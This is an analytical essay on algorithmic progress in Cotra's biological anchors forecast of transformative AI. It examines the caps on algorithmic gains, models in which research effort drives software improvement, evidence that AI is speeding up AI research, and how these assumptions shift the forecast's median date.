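The problem affects some parts of the calculation more than others. In the formula for the neural network anchors, the brain comparison sets F, the FLOP per subjective second, and through it P, the number of parameters. K and α, which set how much data a model needs, come from the training results of real networks. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Cotra relied most on the 2020 language model scaling laws, which the Chinchilla team later corrected, so these two constants clearly describe 2020 algorithms. The lifetime anchor also partly depends on 2020 algorithms, because its 3-OOM increase reflects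 the inefficiency of existing models.

F still matters a lot because it enters the formula twice. The parameter count rises in proportion to F, so with α at 0.8 the requirement grows as F^1.8. If the penalty for 2020 algorithms should have been 100 instead of 10, the requirement would be about 63 times higher, and if it should have been 1, the requirement would be about 63 times lower. Either error is 1.8 OOM, as much as the medium-horizon requirement falls in 12 years at Cotra's initial rate.

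The evolution anchor counts the computation done in animal nervous systems, so it is not tied to 2020. Someone using the same assumptions in 2000 would also have arrived at 1e41 FLOP and, with a halving time of two years, would have expected the requirement to fall to 1e38 by 2020. Cotra instead starts the decline from 1e41 in 2020. Arguably, 1e41 FLOP is what it would take to repeat evolution with no knowledge of how to build a mind, in which case the decline should have started long before 2020.

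For the other anchors, the direction of the error is unclear. The compute requirements are too low if the comparisons with nature overrated 2020 algorithms, and too high if they underrated them, in which case progress should be counted from an earlier year. Cotra's distributions are wide enough to cover an error of one or two OOM in any single anchor, but four of the six anchors use the same value of F, so an error in F would shift all four in the same direction.

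## Why is there a ceiling on total gains, and why does it differ by anchor?

Cotra's model has a ceiling because a compute requirement that kept halving for 80 years would become implausibly low. The ceiling differs by anchor because the anchors that need the most compute also assume the most wasteful training, so better algorithms can save more. Cotra set the caps by judgement, from 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor to 5 for the evolution anchor, and they are probably too low. If all the progress measured on language models counted towards transformative AI, developers would already have used up the caps for four of the six anchors.

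Without a cap, a two-year halving time would mean 40 halvings between 2020 and 2100, reducing compute requirements by 12 OOM. The medium-horizon requirement would fall to 3e22 FLOP, about thirty times less than a human brain performs while growing up. A seven-year trend in image classifiers is a poor reason to assume such a large fall, though it may be possible. Some limit must exist because a computer of a given size can run only a finite number of programs, but this doesn't establish how far away the limit is.

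### What the caps stand for

Cotra's reasoning is clearest for the evolution anchor, which assumes that researchers' training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. But natural selection was not optimised to save computation. She points out that population size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, and was probably far larger than evolving intelligence required. Survival and reproduction are also a noisy test of ability. Researchers could use smaller populations and test directly for the behaviour they want.

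The lifetime anchor has much less room for algorithmic gains. Its median requirement of 1e28 FLOP is only 4 OOM above the brain's 1e24, so it already assumes a fairly efficient learner. The other anchors are in between. Under the long-horizon anchor, for example, a model typically acts for a subjective year before it gets useful feedback. A method that gave equally good feedback after a day would save about 2.5 OOM. The same method would save little under the short-horizon anchor, where feedback typically comes after half a minute.

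This argument is plausible but not conclusive. If training TAI took 1e41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, every idea researchers had in 2020 for using less compute must have been inadequate, and their later ideas might be too. The evidence on logic solvers and image classifiers supports Cotra, since progress was faster on harder problems. However, it covers only a few years and measures the speed of progress, while the cap limits the total.

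Cotra's caps are guesses about how much researchers will achieve by 2100, not claims about what physics allows. Even at its cap, the evolution anchor requires 1e36 FLOP, which is 12 OOM more than the 1e24 FLOP a brain uses in 32 years. Measured in OOM, the cap covers about three-tenths of the distance from the 2020 median to the brain's 1e24 for five of the anchors, and half for the lifetime anchor. The comparison is imperfect because babies inherit the results of evolution, but it shows that the caps are far from any known physical limit.

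Cotra thinks progress would more likely slow down than stop. If progress on the medium-horizon anchor continued after 2040 at a quarter of its original rate, it would add less than half an OOM by 2052 and about 2.3 OOM by 2100, for a total gain of 5.3 OOM instead of 3. A hard limit is therefore a reasonable simplification for the next few decades but a poor one for the end of the century.

### The caps against measured rates

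The optimisation software that Hernandez and Brown studied improved by almost 6 OOM in 21 years, which is more than Cotra's largest cap allows over 80 years. Language models use a different kind of algorithm, so their progress is a more relevant test. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the forecast uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. The table shows how many years it would take from 2020 to reach each cap at that rate and at three others from earlier sections.

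| Rate of progress | 2 OOM (lifetime, short-horizon) | 3 OOM (genome, medium-horizon) | 4 OOM (long-horizon) | 5 OOM (evolution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 22 months (Gundlach and colleagues' two later changes) | 12.2 | 18.3 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 8.9 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| 3-fold a year | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold a year (Epoch AI's 2026 guess for all training) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

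If progress cut compute requirements 3-fold a year, it would have reached the lowest caps in 2024 and the 3-OOM caps in 2026. The four anchors with these caps carry 65% of Cotra's weight. It would reach the long-horizon cap in 2028 and the evolution cap in 2030. At 10-fold a year, it would have passed every cap by 2025. At the two slower rates, it would not yet have reached any of them.

If language model gains count in full towards TAI, the caps are hard to defend. The forecast would then predict that the short-horizon requirement levels off around 2024, but studies that include language models from 2024 and 2025 still find rapid progress. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b finds gains of 2- to 5-fold a year, which implies a total of 1.5 to 3.5 OOM over five years. Over that period, any rate above about 2.5-fold a year would exhaust the 2-OOM caps, and a rate of 4-fold would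 also exhaust the 3-OOM caps.

A user who accepts these measurements should therefore raise the caps as well as shorten the halving times. With a threefold yearly gain and Cotra's caps, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its minimum in 2026 and stay there for the rest of the century.

The caps could still be right if only part of the progress carries over to TAI. If algorithms improve 3-fold per year and a third of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, helps with TAI, progress would reach the medium-horizon cap around 2039, about when it would at Cotra's own rate. Developments since 2020 would then barely test the caps.

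This defence works better for some anchors than for others. The short-horizon anchor is closest to ordinary language modelling, so gains on language models should apply there if they apply anywhere, yet it has one of the two lowest caps. The case for partial carry-over is stronger for the long-horizon anchor, where a model may have to learn from months of experience, but Cotra already allows 4 OOM of gains for that anchor.

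### Would cheaper simulations of evolution count?

Whether the evolution anchor's cap is too high or too low depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. Cotra's 1e41 FLOP covers only the computation done by animals' nervous systems. A critic in an online debate about the anchor objected that nervous systems evolve in response to an environment, so researchers repeating evolution would have to simulate the environment too. For example, a computer running AlphaGo must keep track of the Go board as well as run the network. The critic did not know how detailed the simulated world would need to be, and thought it could take anywhere from as much computation as a video game to far more than a weather supercomputer can handle.

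A defender of the anchor replied with a rough calculation. Cotra's estimate allows 1e25 FLOP for each second of evolution, so another 4e24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, the extra 4e24 is roughly 1e10 FLOP per second for each square metre, or about 1e12 for each ten-metre square. The defender compared this to a high-end graphics card, and it looked like enough for a detailed physical simulation.

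Most of the 1e21 creatures in Cotra's estimate are tiny worms. The defender also considered giving each worm its own modest graphics card, which would add 7 OOM to the compute required. The defender doubted that the worms mattered that much, and thought shortcuts in the simulation might save as much as 6 OOM.

Another participant questioned whether such savings would come at the rate Cotra assumes. Her halving times come from studies of machine learning, and there is little reason to expect the compute needed to simulate weather, terrain or bodies to fall at the same speed. The defender found it plausible that the anchor's compute requirement would fall more slowly than Cotra assumes, but thought it could also fall faster. A slower fall matters even in the version that needs less compute. If algorithms cut the compute for the nervous systems by 5 OOM and the environment still takes 4e24 FLOP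 per second, the total falls only from 1.4e25 to about 4e24 FLOP per second, a 3.5-fold reduction, or about half an OOM.

The defender also pointed out that the spreadsheet has a separate entry for each anchor, so users can choose a slower rate for this one. The other participant replied that being able to change the rate does not make the original one right. Both thought the evolution anchor had little effect on their own forecasts, and the defender treated it as a loose upper bound on the compute TAI could need.

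They did not settle whether the 6 OOM of savings should count towards the cap, which depends on when the savings become available. If researchers could already have designed a simulation that needed less compute in 2020, with smaller populations and clearer tests, the savings belong in the starting requirement. The anchor would then begin at 1e35 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon anchor, and algorithms could improve from there. If the savings depend on later discoveries, they are algorithmic progress, and they would exceed the 5-OOM cap by themselves. Including them in both the starting requirement and algorithmic progress would double-count them.

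The same question arises for gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how to change each parameter instead of trying random mutations. Yudkowsky argued that accounting for gradient descent had moved estimates about ten OOM from the evolution figure towards the figure for an individual brain. This shift is twice the cap, and researchers knew about gradient descent long before 2020. Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), similarly calls the evolution anchor somewhat implausible, because gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search and developers can build in human knowledge that evolution had to discover. He therefore lowers the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Lowering the weight is a better response than raising the cap, because he objects to the 2020 starting point.

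### Later estimates of the limit

Epoch AI published a forecast in 2023 that treats the limit as uncertain. Its Direct Approach model compares affordable compute with a compute requirement, as Cotra's does, but without the biological anchors. It extrapolates a language model scaling law to estimate how much compute would produce a model whose scientific writing people could not reliably tell from an expert's. Algorithmic progress depends on three inputs, and each run of the simulation draws a new value for each of them:

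- The baseline rate is the speed of past progress on image classifiers, 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78.
- The domain transfer multiplier is how fast progress towards TAI is compared with that baseline.
- The limit is the largest total gain that algorithms can achieve after 2023.

The gain in year t is

A(t) = 10^a × (1 − exp(−10^(r × (t − 2022)) / 10^a))

where a is the limit in OOM and r is the baseline rate times the multiplier. Progress is almost exponential until the last OOM or so. In the year when uncapped growth would reach the limit, the formula gives 63% of it, which is only 0.2 OOM short. This is much closer to a hard stop than Cotra's smooth curve.

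The transfer multiplier makes explicit the adjustment Cotra made when she lengthened the measured halving times. Epoch AI set the multiplier's distribution by polling its staff. The median is about 0.66, so progress towards TAI would typically be about two-thirds as fast as progress on image classifiers. The distribution also gives about a one in five chance that progress towards TAI would be faster than on the classifiers. With the central values, the compute requirement halves about every 14 months. The appendix still lists a higher average baseline of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, which matches an earlier staff poll.

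Epoch AI's limit also comes from a staff poll, with a median of about 5.2 OOM and an 80% interval from 2.2 to 12. Cotra's caps average about 3.1 OOM when weighted by the weights she gives the anchors, and they include the progress made between 2020 and 2023. Epoch AI's distribution gives slightly better than even odds that the limit is above 5 OOM, Cotra's highest cap, and about a 20% chance that it is below 3. At the central rate, gaining 5.2 OOM would take about 20 years.

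The Direct Approach model uses a single distribution for the limit, so it also drops Cotra's idea that a more demanding requirement leaves more room for improvement. In the simulation, a run with a very high compute requirement is no more likely to have a high limit than any other run. If Cotra is right about the link, the model overstates the difficulty of the most demanding cases. Its advantage is that it includes uncertainty about the limit in the forecast, whereas Cotra's model uses a fixed number for each anchor.

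Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a much larger estimate in its rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The note estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOM, with a range of 9 to 15.

The first part compares GPT-6 with a person. Forethought published the note before GPT-6 existed and assumed the model would take 1e29 FLOP to train, compared with 1e24 for a human brain while growing up. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, the model is 5 OOM less efficient than a person, so at least 5 OOM of gains remain.

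The second part estimates how far software could improve on the brain, and adds another 4 to 10 OOM. Software could do better partly because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, often with poor learning material. Brains are also biologically constrained, and people can share what they know only through language. Evolution is a blind search, and people vary widely in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is far from the best possible design.

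These numbers imply a far lower minimum than Cotra's. Her lifetime anchor stops falling at 1e26 FLOP, 100 times the brain's figure, whereas taking 12 OOM from 1e29 leaves 1e17 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. It is hard to be confident in this result. The first part of the calculation assumes that a FLOP is as useful in GPT-6 as in a brain, and it counts a child's learning but not the evolution that prepared the child to learn. The second part is a judgement about designs that nobody has built.

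Forethought's estimate also differs from Cotra's caps because it sets aside human constraints. Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before software reaches its limits. If software improved 3-fold a year, gaining 12 OOM would take about 25 years, so these limits would not stop progress before the middle of the century. The estimate is a reason to doubt that software has only 2 or 3 OOM of improvement left, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining improvement researchers will achieve by 2100.

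Forethought has not settled on an exact figure. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 13 OOM for software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is a related forecast that also simulates progress up to an effective limit. In a comment on it, the person who made the estimate accepted that the range should be much wider than the one in the simulation, and suggested that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

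## Should the halving time be constant or depend on research effort?

The halving time should probably depend on research effort, because software improves when people, and increasingly AI systems, work on it. A constant halving time gives the same answer as long as research effort grows at a steady rate. It becomes inaccurate if that growth slows or AI takes over much of the research, and either could happen in the decades Cotra's forecast covers.

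In Cotra's model, the fall in the compute requirement depends only on the year. The medium-horizon requirement halves in the two years after 2020 whether AI companies spend $1 billion or $100 billion on research in that time. It also halves at the same speed whether AI systems can do none of the research or nearly all of it. This assumption is awkward in a forecast of transformative AI, because one of Cotra's examples of such a system is an automated scientist, and weaker systems would presumably help AI researchers some years before one exists.

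### Software that improves with research

Economists have a standard equation for technologies that improve with research. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth, and others have since applied it to crops, computer chips and software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The terms are:

- A is the efficiency of software. If the compute requirement halves, A doubles. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A.
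- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If it is below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. If β is 0, it gets no harder. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research input can produce.
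- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Cotra's assumption is the special case in which λ and β are both 0. The growth rate is then θ, and the halving time is 0.693/θ, so a two-year halving time implies that θ is about 0.35 a year.

To find the steady rate in the general case, suppose that A grows at a constant rate g(A) and research input at a constant rate g(I). The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. On the right, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g(A) while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g(I). These cancel only if β × g(A) = λ × g(I), which gives

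g(A) = r × g(I), where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to research. On a steady path, software efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of research input, so the halving time is the doubling time of research input divided by r. If r is 1, Cotra's two-year halving time requires research input to double every two years. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the full gain of 3 OOM would then require a thousandfold increase in research input.

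AI companies have been increasing their research effort much faster than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research input triples every year, a two-year halving time implies an r of only about 0.32. The 8.4-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models implies about 0.9.

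### What happens when research input changes

If λ and β both equal 1, then r is 1 and the equation simplifies to dA/dt = θ × I, so a unit of research always adds the same amount to A. If research input has also doubled every two years for a long time, the compute requirement has halved every two years as well.

Now suppose research input stops growing. Researchers keep working, but each year's work adds the same amount to a growing A. The next halving of the compute requirement takes 2.9 years, the second 5.8 years, and the third 11.5 years.

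If research input instead starts doubling every year, the next halving takes 1.6 years, the one after that takes 1.2 years, and later ones approach one year. The table applies both cases to the medium-horizon anchor and stops progress at Cotra's cap of 3 OOM.

| Years after the change | Input still doubles every two years (FLOP) | Input stops growing (FLOP) | Input doubles every year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
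| 0 | 3e34 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| 5 | 5e33 | 1.1e34 | 1.8e33 |
| 10 | 9e32 | 7e33 | 6e31 |
| 20 | 3e31 | 4e33 | 3e31 |

The second column also shows the result of a constant two-year halving time. If research input stopped growing, this constant would underestimate the compute requirement after 20 years by a factor of more than 100. If input doubled every year, the requirement would reach the cap after about 11 years instead of 20.

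Cotra's spending assumptions fit a constant halving time fairly well until the early 2040s, when spending on the largest training run stops doubling every two years. If research budgets followed the same path and r were about 1, the compute requirement would halve roughly every two years until then and more slowly afterward. The slowdown would matter little for most of her anchors, which are close to their caps by that point.

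### When AI does the research

When humans do the research, r sets how fast software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, r also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, because better software then lets them do more research.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version. Let A be the amount of research, in hours of human-equivalent work, that AI systems do with a given amount of compute. If the stock of compute is fixed at c, total research input is c × A. Substituting this for I gives

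(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, which Cotra calls "foom". If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, which Cotra calls "fizzle". If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and 71% as long if r is 2. In the second case, if the first doubling takes a year, the model implies that A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Real software would reach some limit first, and the simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allow between 6 and 16 OOM of further gains after full automation. Even the low end of that range is more than any of Cotra's caps.

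The threshold matters less over short periods than this suggests. With the values that Erdil and colleagues estimate for a chess program, a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, r is about 0.8 and each doubling takes around 6% longer than the last. After ten doublings, or 3 OOM, the next would take less than twice as long as the first. This slowdown is technically a fizzle, but the ten doublings would still use up Cotra's whole allowance for the medium-horizon anchor.

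Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers now. Software would then improve much faster than it does today, at least at first, even if r were too low for the pace to keep rising.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

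Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on these ideas in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Like Cotra's report, which inspired it, his forecast is based on effective compute, but it also models the period when AI can do some of the work of research and people still do the rest.

He measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put AI to work on the task within a year. He estimates that it would take about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of these tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

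The period is short because automation speeds up the research that leads to further automation. When AI takes over some research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, so software improves faster. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI perform more tasks. But the remaining tasks still limit the pace. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full-length version, gives an example from the wider economy, where an infinite supply of cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if machinery and technology were held fixed.

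This feedback, from AI that falls short of transformative but already helps with research, moves the median date from about 2053 to about 2043. Davidson notes that, for a given compute requirement, a slower transition from weak to strong AI brings strong AI sooner, because useful weaker systems arrive earlier and have longer to help. Better software accounts for only part of the ten-year shift, since his model also includes growing investment in AI.

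Davidson estimated the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This method follows from the steady-state formula above and needs only two numbers, but the estimate can be badly wrong if software efficiency and research input have not been growing steadily.

### How large are the returns?

The best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day to check proposed improvements. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the whole equation to the data, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates therefore gave an estimate that was almost three times too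 high, and above 1 instead of below it.

For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research input by the number of different authors who published papers on the subject. They began with a very wide range of plausible values for r, with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that single rate.

| Area | Doubling time of efficiency | Returns to research, r | 90% interval |
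|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates of r are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. SAT solvers have a higher r than image classifiers even though they improved much more slowly, because far fewer new people were entering SAT research.

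These numbers are high compared with estimates for productivity in the United States as a whole, for which Erdil and colleagues found an r of about 0.25 and an earlier study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others found about 0.32. The second figure matches the r that Cotra's fastest rate implies if research input triples every year. If the estimates in the table are right, Cotra's rates therefore look too slow for AI software, at least while companies keep expanding research input at this speed.

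But the estimates depend heavily on what counts as research input. For a chess program, it could be the few people working on that program, or everyone who works on game-playing software. A count of authors also leaves out the compute they use for experiments. If that compute has grown faster than the number of authors, so has total research input, and r is lower than the values in the table.

The researchers also measured different quantities from the one in the theory. The equation for automated research is about how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute, whereas the computer vision result is about the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning result is about the amount of experience a system needs. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, where the data are best, and concludes that the evidence for accelerating growth from software alone is not strong.

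### Would a shortage of compute hold research back?

The formula for automated research, c × A, accounts only for thinking, but researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold but the compute for experiments stays the same, most of them may be unable to test their ideas.

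A simple way to include this is to write research input as

I = L^s × E^(1 − s)

where L is the labour of human and AI researchers, E is the compute for experiments, and s is labour's share of research spending. If companies spend their money efficiently, that share also measures how much extra labour helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With s at one-third and E fixed, doubling the labour raises research input by only 26%. The returns that matter for acceleration are then a third of r: about 0.28 for chess, 0.48 for computer vision and 1.18 for SAT solvers. Only SAT solvers stay above 1.

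This calculation assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Acceleration is more likely if extra thinking can easily make up for missing experiments, but if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, compute limits research input however many AI researchers there are. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth from how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

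Compute could also hold progress back in another way. Some of the most important algorithms help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until developers train with more compute. Automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could then make many discoveries that nobody could yet use.

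Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that do more with small runs, as university groups already do. AI research on a fixed stock of chips could therefore still be fast, but only if researchers switched to looking for such algorithms.

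The dispute matters less for Cotra's forecast than for the idea of an explosion driven by software alone, because companies in her model can afford more compute every year and so would also have more for experiments. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that growth driven by feedback from both software and hardware requires weaker conditions than growth driven by feedback from software alone. In Cotra's model, a shortage of compute would delay the effects of automated research and might limit them, but it would not remove them.

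### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers can now look for these effects directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. In their model this happens if

r × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On that scale the last factor is about 6.5, so acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

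They then compare this with what Anthropic's own engineers report. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Engineers surveyed for a 2026 report on another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI had given them no help at the start, the gain was about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. By this estimate AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, since productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

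The result could easily change with different inputs. The threefold rate of software progress comes from the study of language model pre-training. With Epoch AI's 2026 guess of tenfold a year for all training, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below either threshold. Research input has probably also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

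In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence shows that AI has changed how researchers work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company whose staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report that, in a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

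More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, however. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. An eightfold rise in code with less than a doubling of pace is roughly what to expect if coding is only one part of the work and other parts, such as running experiments, take as long as before.

METR found similar evidence in an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, very roughly, that a 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. It then gave six AI models the March 2026 version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues add that the agents found some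 improvements cheaply but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars.

One explanation is that AI agents quickly find the easy improvements and then run out. They also started from a version that people had already spent a long time improving, which makes this a hard test. Better agents might find ideas that these ones missed, and a contest on one small model is weak evidence about research that uses thousands of chips.

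AI might also speed up only part of the research. The parts that don't improve would limit overall progress, as in Cotra's example of vision and language. Software would improve quickly for a while and then more slowly, unless AI learned to improve the other parts too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results.

### The case for a constant

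A constant halving time is much easier to understand and criticise. Readers can see that Cotra assumes compute requirements fall 29% a year, compare that rate with a measurement, and change it. A research-input-driven model needs values for λ and β, a forecast of research spending, and estimates of how well labour can replace compute and how much AI will help research at each level of capability. The economists who built the most recent such model wrote that they had almost no evidence for one of its three main parameters, the effect of AI capability on research effort.

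The data also give surprisingly little support for the extra terms. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research input explained progress better than time alone. For US economic productivity, it did not do so to a statistically significant degree. For chess it did, but the version with research input did only slightly better on later data left out of the fit. They write that in practice researchers often cannot find any measure of research input that clearly improves on a model without one.

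Part of the reason is that research input and technology have often grown together at steady rates. Their correlation in the US data is 0.974, which makes 66 years of observations worth about as much as three for estimating λ and β separately. Both kinds of model predict a steady trend under these conditions, so the trend can't show which one is right.

AI software has improved at a fairly steady rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about one halving every nine months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. A forecaster who assumed a constant halving time of eight or nine months would have forecast progress well throughout, without any data on research budgets.

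The same record is weaker evidence about the next few decades. The rate was steady while companies were rapidly increasing staff and compute, and they cannot triple their research input every year until 2050, so progress could slow. It could also speed up. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029.

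Cotra's spreadsheet has a single halving time for each anchor, so a user who expects such a speed-up has to shorten the halving time for the whole period. This puts the extra progress in the 2020s, before AI can do most of the research that is supposed to cause it.

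## How much does algorithmic progress move the forecast date?

Algorithmic progress brings the median date in Cotra's model forward by roughly two decades, from around 2070 to around 2050. This shift depends mostly on the caps, the total reduction she allows for each anchor, and much less on how fast the reduction comes. If compute requirements halved every eight months and her caps stayed the same, the median would move by only about a year. If the caps doubled as well, it would move by more than a decade.

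Most of the dates below are calculated from Cotra's inputs, not taken from her report. The calculations use a US GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020 and a hard stop at each cap instead of her smooth curves.

### The medium-horizon anchor, step by step

*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the effects of spending, hardware prices and algorithms multiply, so their contributions in orders of magnitude (OOM) add up. The largest affordable training run in 2025 is 4e26 FLOP. Spending that doubles every two years adds 0.15 OOM a year, and hardware prices that halve every 2.5 years add 0.12, so the largest run grows by 0.27 OOM a year.

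Spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2042, at about $400 billion. After that it grows only as fast as the economy, which adds 0.013 OOM a year, and the total falls to 0.13. On a log scale, the largest affordable run C(t) is

log C(t) = 26.6 + 0.271 × (t − 2025) until 2042.3

log C(t) = 31.3 + 0.133 × (t − 2042.3) from 2042.3 to 2078

In 2078 hardware reaches its limit of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, and from then on the largest run grows only with GDP.

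The medium-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 3e34 FLOP, or 34.48 on the log scale. Without algorithmic progress, developers in 2042 are 34.48 − 31.30 = 3.18 OOM short. The gap shrinks by 0.133 OOM a year, so they can afford the run 24 years later, in 2066.

With Cotra's two-year halving time, the compute requirement reaches its minimum of 3e31 FLOP in 2040. The largest affordable run that year is about 5e30 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the requirement. Developers can first afford a large enough run in 2044, which is 22 years earlier than without algorithmic progress.

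If the requirement instead halves every eight months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured for language models, it reaches the same minimum of 3e31 FLOP in 2026. But a developer can afford only about 1e27 FLOP that year, tens of thousands of times too little. A developer can't afford the minimum until 2044, the same year as when progress is a third as fast.

Removing the cap moves the forecast date to 2033. The compute requirement then falls by 0.45 OOM a year while the largest affordable training run grows by 0.27 OOM a year, so the gap between them closes by 0.72 OOM a year. The gap is 5.6 OOM in 2025, so it takes just under eight years to close.

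| Year | Largest affordable run (FLOP) | Requirement with no progress | With 2-year halving, 3 OOM cap | With 8-month halving, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4e26 | 3e34 | 5e33 | 2e32 |
| 2030 | 9e27 | 3e34 | 9e32 | 9e29 |
| 2035 | 2e29 | 3e34 | 2e32 | 5e27 |
| 2040 | 5e30 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 3e25 |
| 2045 | 4e31 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 2e23 |
| 2070 | 1e35 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 8e11 |

These dates include algorithmic progress from 2020 onward. If the decline in compute requirements starts in 2025, as it does in the spreadsheet when the starting correction is zero, the uncapped date moves from 2033 to 2036 and the capped dates hardly change.

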